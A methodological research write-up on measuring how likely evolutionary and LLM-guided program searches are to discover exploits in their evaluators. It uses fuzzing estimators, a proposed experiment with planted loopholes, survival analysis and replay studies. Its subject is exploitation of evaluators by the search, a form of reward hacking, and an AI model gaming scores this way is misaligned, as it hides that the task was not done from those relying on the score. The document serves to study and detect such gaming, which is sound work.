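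Böhme ran AFL for a week on an image library. After 12 hours, the log had 447 singletons (behaviours seen exactly once) in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would show a new behaviour was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, there were 95 singletons in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million. Because the fuzzer had found no crash, a crash would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of finding one with the next input can be no higher than the chance of finding anything new. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, call the chance of a new bug the residual risk and the chance of anything new the discovery probability.

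A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds there are in total. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. At 24 hours, the same calculation gives about 5,200, suggesting that the search was 98% complete. That second estimate was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

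For exploits, these estimates depend heavily on what counts as a kind. If every program with different text is a separate kind, nearly all programs written by a language model will be singletons, and the estimated chance of finding something new will be close to 100%. If only confirmed exploits count, the estimate will be zero for any search that has found none. Neither estimate is useful, so an experimenter would need a definition in between, such as grouping programs by the share of transactions they schedule, chosen so that a new exploit would fall into a new group.

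### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that the chance of seeing each kind of behavior stays the same, but evolutionary search is designed to change these chances. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes. Early inputs fail the check and behave alike, so singletons become rare and the estimate falls. Then one mutation gets the bytes right, the fuzzer keeps that input as a parent, and its offspring reach a large area of new code.

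Something similar may have happened in Böhme's week-long run. Ten minutes in, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolated coverage for the fifteen-minute mark was 71.7%, but the actual coverage was 83.3%. Eight of Böhme's eleven reported extrapolations were within one percentage point of the actual coverage, but the method missed the one large jump.

Copying adds to the problem because an input that finds a new path becomes a parent, and many of its offspring take the same path. The path soon stops being a singleton, which lowers the estimate even if the chance of finding other new paths has not changed.

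Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They note that the chance of finding a specific error rises during a coverage-guided search, and they propose two new classes of estimator to deal with it. According to Shirai and colleagues, their evaluation showed that the older methods considerably underestimate the remaining risk. Such an underestimate could lead a tester to stop too early.

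Several other corrections exist, none of them a complete solution:

- *Assurances in Software Testing (2018)* points to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use when they search more intensively near earlier finds. It weights each find by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample, so a find that had a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. An evolutionary search may know the chance that it picks a given parent, but seldom the chance that a mutation or a language model produces a given child.
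- Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predict the future rate of discovery while the search is running. Shirai and colleagues report that this cut prediction errors by up to a factor of ten compared with existing methods.
- A third proposal is to wait until singletons are no more common than kinds seen twice, on the theory that coverage feedback has little left to contribute by then. Böhme's run had not reached that point at 24 hours, when the counts were 95 and 42.

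In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) propose a test of the waiting rule before collecting results. They plan to run each fuzzer with and without coverage feedback and check whether the two estimates of reachable code agree once the counts are equal. They will also use artificial programs for which the exact amount of reachable code is known.

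Their definition of adaptive bias would work for exploits as well. If S_G(n) is the number of kinds found after n inputs with feedback and S_B(n) the number without it, the bias at step n is

Γ(n) = [S_G(n+1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n+1) − S_B(n)].

Γ is how much more one additional input is expected to discover with feedback than without it. For LLM-guided program evolution, the search without feedback would be independent sampling from the same language model. Γ would be positive where selection leads the search towards new exploits and negative where it leads away from them.

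Treating whole runs as the samples avoids much of the difficulty because, although each run adapts internally, separate runs from fresh seeds do not influence each other. The number of exploits found in exactly one run, divided by the number of runs, estimates how many new ones another run of the same length would find. For Rajan's three attacks on the tests for software repairs, the counts imply that six tasks were successfully attacked only once, which suggests that a fourth attack would add about two tasks (six divided by three). Three runs are very few, and the estimate would not apply to longer attacks.

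### How far the comparison with exploits holds

The most important difference between fuzzing and an evolutionary search for good solutions is what each rewards. A fuzzer rewards new coverage, which keeps pushing it into code it has not tried. A search for good solutions rewards the score, so it may settle on a valid design and stop exploring long before it finds a loophole, or it may move directly towards one. Fuzzing curves therefore cannot show whether the hazard of discovering a first exploit rises or falls during a run.

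After AFL finds a crash, it records it and continues searching. In evolutionary search, an exploit with a high score becomes a parent and can take over the population, after which any other exploit has to outscore it to spread. Kelly and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in libFuzzer, which stops whenever it finds a bug, so easy bugs hide others until someone fixes them. Nobody fixes the loophole during an ordinary evolutionary run, so the number of distinct exploits may level off much sooner than a fuzzer's count of bugs.

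Exploits are also harder to detect than crashes. Fuzzers detect crashes automatically, so a fuzzing log is a fairly complete record of the crashes that occurred. Because an exploit looks like success until someone checks it, a curve of known exploits also reflects how closely people looked.

The logarithmic growth in the number of distinct bugs found is the result most likely to hold despite these differences, because it comes from the wide spread of difficulty among bugs, not from what the fuzzer rewards. It should hold approximately for distinct exploits pooled over many independent runs if the evaluator has many loopholes whose difficulty varies as widely. If the evaluator has only one or two loopholes, the earlier formula for a single loophole is a better guide. In that formula, the chance of discovery grows roughly in proportion to the budget and then levels off.

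The difference between finding known bugs again and finding new ones should also carry over to exploit search. After researchers close a loophole, they can reasonably test the repair by repeating the search with the budget that first exposed it. If that search finds nothing, this is much weaker evidence that there are no rarer loopholes.

The slopes fitted to fuzzing data should not carry over to evolutionary search with a language model. Böhme and Falk chose OSS-Fuzz programs that could run more than 1,000 inputs per second, so one minute of fuzzing on one machine is over 60,000 evaluations. The IBM group made 24,000 evaluations per task across all its evolutionary runs with GPT-5 mini. A program written by a language model is also a far larger and better-informed step than a few flipped bits, so equal numbers of evaluations would not mean equal amounts of search. The fuzzing curves also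 do not measure severity, since they count each crash once and have no score that could overstate performance.

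## An experiment that could measure the scaling

None of the experiments described so far varied the budget of an evolutionary search while keeping the evaluator fixed and checking every run for a known exploit. Such an experiment is feasible because most of its parts already exist separately. The main obstacle is the number of runs it requires. A sensible design would therefore start with a classical evolutionary algorithm, which uses no language model and needs very little compute per evaluation, and repeat only the most informative comparisons with LLM-guided program evolution.

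### Evaluators with planted loopholes

Suppose the experimenter chooses 30 tasks, one of them the workshop's timetable, and writes a sound evaluator for each. The experimenter then makes five altered copies of each evaluator and plants a single loophole in each copy. The loopholes differ in how many edits an exploit needs and in whether the intermediate steps raise the score, two features that earlier experiments left uncontrolled:

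- one edit
- two edits, the first of which raises the score
- two edits, the first of which lowers the score
- three edits, the first two of which raise the score
- three edits, the first two of which lower the score

Including the sound versions, this makes 180 evaluators. Every task comes in all six versions, so the difficulty of a task can't be mistaken for the difficulty of finding a loophole. If 180 evaluators are too many, a Latin square would require fewer. Lyu and colleagues used one in their training experiments, rotating three groups of non-answers through three insertion rates so that every group occurred at every rate over three seeds.

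The experimenter needs a pilot study to adjust how hard each loophole is to find, so that some runs find it and others do not. For example, dropping any job exploits an evaluator that doesn't check for missing jobs, but if the evaluator checks for 99 of the 100 jobs, only dropping the remaining one works. The table shows three loopholes tuned so that 20% of runs find each one within 10,000 evaluations. It is based on the assumption that selection keeps a first edit that raises the score and discards one that lowers it.

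| Loophole | Chance of each edit, per evaluation | Runs with an exploit after 10,000 evaluations | After 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 0.000022 | 20% | 59% |
| Two edits, first raises the score | 0.000082 | 20% | 84% |
| Two edits, first lowers the score | 0.0047 | 20% | 59% |

The three loopholes look equally dangerous at the smaller budget, but at the larger one, about 50 runs per loophole would be enough to distinguish a discovery rate of 59% from one of 84%.

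Roth and colleagues automatically detected exploits planted in their text games, but they caution that their method assumes a clean starting environment and is poorly suited to environments with existing bugs. This limitation also applies to the experiment proposed here, so every task also needs a hidden test.

The experiment should include one evaluator that almost any search would exploit. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer that was in the wrong format, and their model began to exploit it at step 150. If a search doesn't exploit such an evaluator, or the detector misses the exploit, finding no exploits in other evaluators means little.

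### Dividing the budget

All arms of the experiment must use the same method of variation. For a classical algorithm, this means the same types of mutation at the same rates. For LLM-guided evolution, it means the same model version, prompt template, sampling settings and access to files. In the memory-eviction study, by contrast, the model changed along with the number of iterations.

A full factorial design, with three levels each of population, generations and runs, would have 27 arms. The eight below are enough for the main comparisons.

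| Arm | Population | Generations | Runs per set | Evaluations per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Wide | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Deep | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Many short runs | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| One long run | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Random parents | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Independent sampling | – | – | – | 100,000 |
| Larger total | 200 | 200 | 20 | 800,000 |

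The first five arms divide the same total number of evaluations differently among population, generations and runs. If extra evaluations are only extra draws, all five arms should be equally likely to produce an exploit in at least one run. The last arm doubles population, generations and runs, so the total grows eightfold while the ratios between them stay the same.

Every arm runs on every evaluator, so arms and loophole types form a complete factorial. Averaging over all loopholes would hide whether wide searches tend to do best on one type and deep searches on another.

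Independent sampling shows how many exploits come from the number of draws alone, but unlike evolution, it neither selects candidates nor builds on earlier ones. The arm with random parents separates the effects of these two differences by making the same mutations as the baseline but choosing parents regardless of score. If the baseline finds more exploits than this arm, selection is responsible. If this arm finds more than independent sampling, accumulated edits help even without selection.

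When a language model writes the programs, search methods can use very different numbers of tokens for the same number of evaluations. In the IBM runs, Oved and colleagues found that an independent sample took 4,100 to 6,000 tokens, about a sixth as many as an evolutionary proposal, because its prompt contains no earlier programs. Sampling six times as many programs would therefore use about as many tokens as one evolutionary arm and add a comparison at equal tokens. The evaluation count should include failed programs, because 38% of independent samples on the Cloudcast task returned an error, and dropping them would overstate the exploit rate per evaluation.

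### Timing the first exploit

For each run, the experimenter records which evaluation produced the first exploit. Many runs will end without one, and it would be wrong either to count them as safe forever or to leave them out. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for trials where some patients are still alive at the end, treats these runs as censored observations, meaning that the first exploit, if it ever occurred, would come after the last evaluation.

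The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of runs still clean after n evaluations:

S(n) = Π (1 − dᵢ/rᵢ),

where the product runs over every point up to n at which an exploit appeared, dᵢ is the number of runs with their first exploit at that point, and rᵢ is the number still running and clean just before it. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 1,000 evaluations. Three produce their first exploit at evaluations 100, 300 and 600, and one crashes at 400 without having produced any. The clean share falls to 9/10, then to 8/10, and then by a further seventh, because only seven clean runs are left at evaluation 600. The result is 69%, so the estimated run-level exploit rate is 31%.

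The method assumes that a crashed run would have been as likely as the others to produce an exploit later. A run that crashes because a candidate has deleted the evaluator's files violates this assumption, so someone should inspect every crashed run.

To test whether the hazard rises, the experimenter can fit a Weibull distribution:

S(n) = exp[−(n/λ)^k].

The scale λ measures how long discovery takes, and the shape k determines whether the hazard stays flat (k = 1), rises (k > 1) or falls (k < 1). If 2.5% of runs have found an exploit by some budget, doubling the budget raises the share to 3.5% with k = 0.5, to 4.9% with k = 1 and to 9.6% with k = 2.

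For the planted loopholes, theory predicts that the shape k should, early in a run, be close to the number of edits the loophole requires if selection can accumulate them one at a time, and close to 1 if selection rejects the intermediate steps. Once many runs have all but the last edit, the hazard levels off and the fitted k falls gradually towards 1. The experimenter should record these predictions before the first run. A k well below its prediction would suggest that the search settles on valid solutions and stops approaching the loophole.

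The experimenter should fit a separate λ for each evaluator, because a mixture of easy and hard loopholes makes a constant hazard look like a falling one. The experimenter should also count exploits in the initial population separately, since they appear before any selection.

If a search stops at its first honest success, it can't go on to produce an exploit, which complicates measuring the time to an exploit. The experimenter can define honest success in advance as a candidate that reaches a set level on the hidden test. Suppose each evaluation has a 0.0001 chance of producing an exploit and a 0.0003 chance of honest success, and a run has up to 10,000 evaluations. About 25% of runs will end in an exploit, and this is the share a user of the search would see. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats honest successes as ordinary censoring would give 63%, a useful estimate of the share if success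 never ended a run.

Statisticians call this a competing risk and estimate a separate hazard for each outcome. Lyu and colleagues did so for competing loopholes. The hazard that exploitation of a loophole would take off rose about tenfold with each unit of log exposure. The interval was wide, from 5.1 to 58.8, because there were only 14 such events. In an experiment on budget, the simplest remedy is to let every run continue after it finds a good valid solution. The experimenter can then check whether exploits become more or less likely after that point.

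### When a long run can stand in for shorter ones

A run of 1,000 generations contains a run of 100, so one set of long runs can supply results for every smaller number of generations. Oved and colleagues compared budgets this way in their 600 runs, without any additional searches. They took each run's best score so far at each iteration up to 200 and averaged over all possible choices of 1 to 40 runs.

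The shortcut works only if the search behaves the same way whatever its planned length. That would not hold if the algorithm makes smaller changes as it nears its planned end, or if the prompt tells a language model how many iterations remain. Comparing a modest number of new short runs with the beginnings of the long ones would show whether they match. The shortcut also cannot replace the wide arm, because the first 100 candidates in a population of 1,000 did not evolve as a population of 100.

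Results for two budgets taken from the same runs are not independent, so a test that assumes separate groups will misestimate the error. The hazard analysis avoids this problem because at each point it considers only the runs that have not yet found an exploit.

### Replays from saved populations

A hazard curve describes runs as a group, but replays can show whether an individual run has moved closer to an exploit. The experimenter saves the run's population at several points, restarts the search many times from each saved population with new random seeds, and counts how many restarts find the exploit.

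Biologists devised the method for a similar question. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, studied one of twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria that had been evolving in separate flasks since 1988. The flasks contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, the population Blount studied evolved the ability to do so. Either the necessary mutation had been extremely rare all along (a constant hazard), or earlier mutations had made it more likely (a rising hazard).

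The twelve flasks alone could not settle this. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population had evolved the Cit+ phenotype by 2025, which leaves one event and eleven censored observations. But the laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Blount could restart evolution from different generations. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells evolved the phenotype, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved it significantly more often, so the hazard had risen. Blount and colleagues first published these replays in 2008.

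Replays can be much more detailed in computer experiments. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, evolved 200 populations of self-copying programs, of which 16 learned to link a cue to the right response. For four successful lineages, they restarted evolution 50 times from every 50th step, then did the same from every step in the stretch where the chance of learning had risen most. In one lineage, learning evolved in 20% of restarts from step 400, 44% from step 450 and 84% from step 500.

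Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) wrote a guide to the method for evolutionary computing, *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, and tried it on a small programming problem. Only 3 of 1,000 runs solved the problem. They restarted each of those three runs 100 times from every generation before its solution. In one run, the success rate of the restarts jumped from 1% to 40% in one generation, although the best score in the population did not change. In another, the success rate fell substantially before the run succeeded. If exploits behave the same way, it may not be possible to tell from the best score that a run is approaching one.

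To test the hazard, an experiment on exploits should depart from these examples by giving every replay the same number of further evaluations. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend that all replays end at the same total number of generations, so later restarts get less time. With a flat hazard and a 20% exploit rate over 200 generations, restarts from generation 0 would find the exploit 20% of the time, but restarts from generation 100 would find it only 11% of the time. The search would seem to be moving away from the exploit even though the hazard was constant.

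The experimenter should also choose runs at random from those still clean at the chosen generation. Ferguson and Ofria replayed only lineages that had succeeded, and they note that the chance of success generally rises in such lineages because they were selected for succeeding. A set of successful runs would show a rise even if the average run were getting no closer to an exploit.

Suppose 10% of restarts from generation 100 find an exploit. Every run might have a 10% chance, or one run in ten might be almost certain to find it while the rest have no chance. The hazard at that point is similar in both cases, but twenty restarts from each of 20 runs would easily distinguish them. The restarts would also help explain a falling hazard, which can mean either that individual runs are moving away from the exploit or that the vulnerable runs have already found it.

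Ferguson and Lalejini advise saving the whole population, because restarts from smaller samples have given biased results. An experimenter can save a classical run later by repeating it with the same random seed. Hosted language models rarely return identical text twice, so LLM-guided runs have to be saved as they happen, including the archive of past programs and its division into islands.

An experimenter can identify what causes a rise in the exploit rate by using altered restarts, which Ferguson and Lalejini call "engineered replays". The experimenter could remove the candidates that carry the first edit of a two-edit exploit and see whether the rate drops. Restarting with parents chosen at random would show whether the population is already close to the loophole or still needs selection to reach it.

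### How many runs

The usual standard for sample sizes is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. By that standard, distinguishing an exploit rate of 2.5% from 5% takes about 900 runs per arm, while distinguishing 20% from 40% takes about 80.

The lower rate is realistic for accidental loopholes, since 2.5% of the IBM group's winners on transaction scheduling were exploits. Their 200-iteration runs used an average of about 4.9 million tokens. 900 such runs would use 4.4 billion tokens, and an arm with twice as many iterations would use at least twice as many tokens.

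Even then, the experiment would have to test whether the hazard is flat, not just compare the results at each budget, because a flat hazard would already produce a rise from 2.5% to 4.9% when the budget doubles.

What matters for that test is the number of exploits rather than the number of runs. When most runs end clean, the number of first exploits needed to tell a shape k from 1 is roughly

(2.8 / ln k)²,

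which gives 48 for k = 1.5 and 16 for k = 2. Suppose k is 1.5 and the experimenter makes runs of 400 iterations.

| Runs with an exploit by iteration 200 | By iteration 400 | Runs needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.9% | 700 | 6.8 billion |
| 20% | 47% | 100 | 1 billion |

Making the planted loopholes moderately easy to find therefore saves most of the tokens. The token figures are minimums, because prompts tend to grow as a run proceeds. Replays would take about another billion tokens, assuming ten restarts from an early and a late point in each of ten runs, with 200 iterations per restart.

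The full design is feasible with a classical algorithm. With eight sets per arm on each of the 180 evaluators, all eight arms need about 2.2 billion evaluations. Ferguson and Lalejini made 100 million evaluations in their original runs and up to 2.4 billion in the replays, where each evaluation ran a short program on 100 test cases. The classical experiment can test whether the analysis recovers the hazards that the experimenter built in, before anyone uses a billion tokens, although it cannot show how a language model would behave.

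### Errors in detection

Planted loopholes allow nearly perfect detection, but unplanned exploits need a human or a language model to judge them. At low exploit rates, small errors in judgement matter a great deal. If the detector has a specificity of 98%, it wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. When such a detector flags 2.5% of all runs, most of the flags could be false. The standard correction is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

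where sensitivity is the share of real exploits that the detector catches. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be about 0.6%, and four of every five flags would be false alarms.

Errors can also make a trend look weaker. With the same detector, true rates of 2.5% and 5% would appear as 4.2% and 6.4%, so a doubling would look like an increase of about 50%.

False alarms can create a trend, because longer runs have more candidates to misjudge. A reviewer who wrongly flags only one clean program in 10,000 will flag 2% of clean runs with 200 programs and 3.9% of those with 400. Exploit discovery at a flat hazard would produce the same pattern. Runs on the sound evaluators can check for this, since any growth in flags there comes from either false alarms or a loophole that nobody knew about.

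Measuring a detector's specificity takes many examples. Lyu and colleagues had two people label 150 responses without seeing the detector's verdicts, and the labels agreed with the detector every time. But no errors in 150 cases is still compatible with an error rate as high as about 2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no errors.

Auditors should review the winners and a random sample of programs that never had the top score. They should not know a program's score, its arm or how late in the run it appeared, because a reviewer who expects long searches to produce more exploits may examine late programs more closely. The random sample is mainly useful for estimating how many exploits the automatic checks miss. On its own, it is a poor way to find the first exploit. If a run has 10,000 candidates and 20 are exploits, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including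 one. When auditors find a new kind of exploit, they can write a detector for it and run it on the complete logs of all arms.

### Severity

To measure severity, the experimenter rescores the leading candidate at each budget on fresh cases and compares that score with its score on the hidden test. The experimenter has to decide before collecting the data whether to express the comparison as a difference or a ratio.

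Reporting the exploit rate, along with the median and 90th percentile of severity for the exploited runs alone, is more informative than reporting a single average. If 5% of winners are exploits, the median severity over all runs hardly reflects them, while one extreme score can dominate the mean. A rising median among exploited runs would mean that typical exploits are getting worse. If only the 90th percentile rises, larger searches are finding a few extreme exploits.

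Estimating the upper tail takes many runs. With 80 runs and an exploit rate of 40%, there are 32 exploited runs, and only about three lie above the 90th percentile. The maximum is even less reliable. In their token study, Oved and colleagues point out that the bootstrap, the usual way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, does not work properly for a sample maximum. They used a different resampling method for results that depended on a maximum.

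Severity on the sound evaluators shows how much the score overstates performance without a loophole, for instance because the search has overfitted to the visible cases. The effect of the loophole is how much more severity grows on the altered copies than on the sound evaluators.

### Why the evaluators need sampling too

A thousand runs on one evaluator give a precise exploit rate for that evaluator but little evidence about others. Suppose differences between evaluators account for a tenth of the variation in whether runs contain an exploit. Then 900 runs split evenly across ten evaluators would estimate the average exploit rate about as precisely as 90 independent runs. The same 900 runs split across 225 evaluators, four on each, would be about as precise as 690 independent runs. Comparing budgets on the same evaluators removes differences in their average rates, but the effect of budget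 can still vary between evaluators.

The main weakness of planted loopholes is that the average hazard depends on which types the experimenter plants. Planting mostly chains of rewarded edits will produce a hazard that rises on average, while planting single edits will produce a flat one. The average therefore has no meaning outside the experiment, and the experimenter should report results separately for each type.

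The experimenter also needs a random sample of published evaluators, unmodified and paired with hidden tests, to learn which type of loophole is common in practice. The experimenter could then use replays and the shape of the hazard on these evaluators to tell whether accidental loopholes behave more like single edits or like chains.

### How to interpret the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
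|---|---|
| k is close to 1, all equal-total arms agree, and later restarts do no better than earlier ones | Extra budget only adds draws |
| k is above 1, the baseline beats random parents, and later restarts find more exploits | Selection leads runs towards loopholes |
| k is below 1, and restarts from the same runs find fewer exploits at later points | Runs settle on valid solutions and move away from loopholes |
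| k is below 1, but restarts from the same runs do equally well at every point | Vulnerable runs found their exploits early, and the others were always safer |
| Random parents match the baseline, and both beat independent sampling | Accumulated edits matter, but selection does not |
| The wide arm wins on some loopholes and the deep arm on others | No single measure of budget can predict the exploit rate |
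| The hazard is flat, but the 90th percentile of severity keeps rising | Larger searches find exploits at the same rate, but the worst ones are more extreme |
| Flags on the sound evaluators grow with budget | The detector is making errors, or the evaluators have unknown loopholes |
| No arm finds an exploit, even on the easiest evaluator | The experiment could not have detected a trend |

### What ordinary papers could report

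Most researchers who use evolutionary search will never run this experiment. Their papers could still supply much of the missing evidence at little cost if they reported the following:

- how many runs they started, finished, abandoned or replaced, and why
- the population, generations, evaluations and tokens for each run
- the evaluation at which each run's first known exploit appeared, or at which a clean run ended
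- what they counted as an exploit, and how far it had to fall short of the task
- which candidates they checked, who or what checked them, and the estimated error rate
- exploits among winners and among other candidates, as separate counts
- the leading candidate's visible and hidden scores at several budgets
- every change to the evaluator, with the runs made before and after it
- whether the search could read the scoring code, the test cases or full error messages
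- a log of every candidate with its parents, its score and a direct measure of how much of the task it completed
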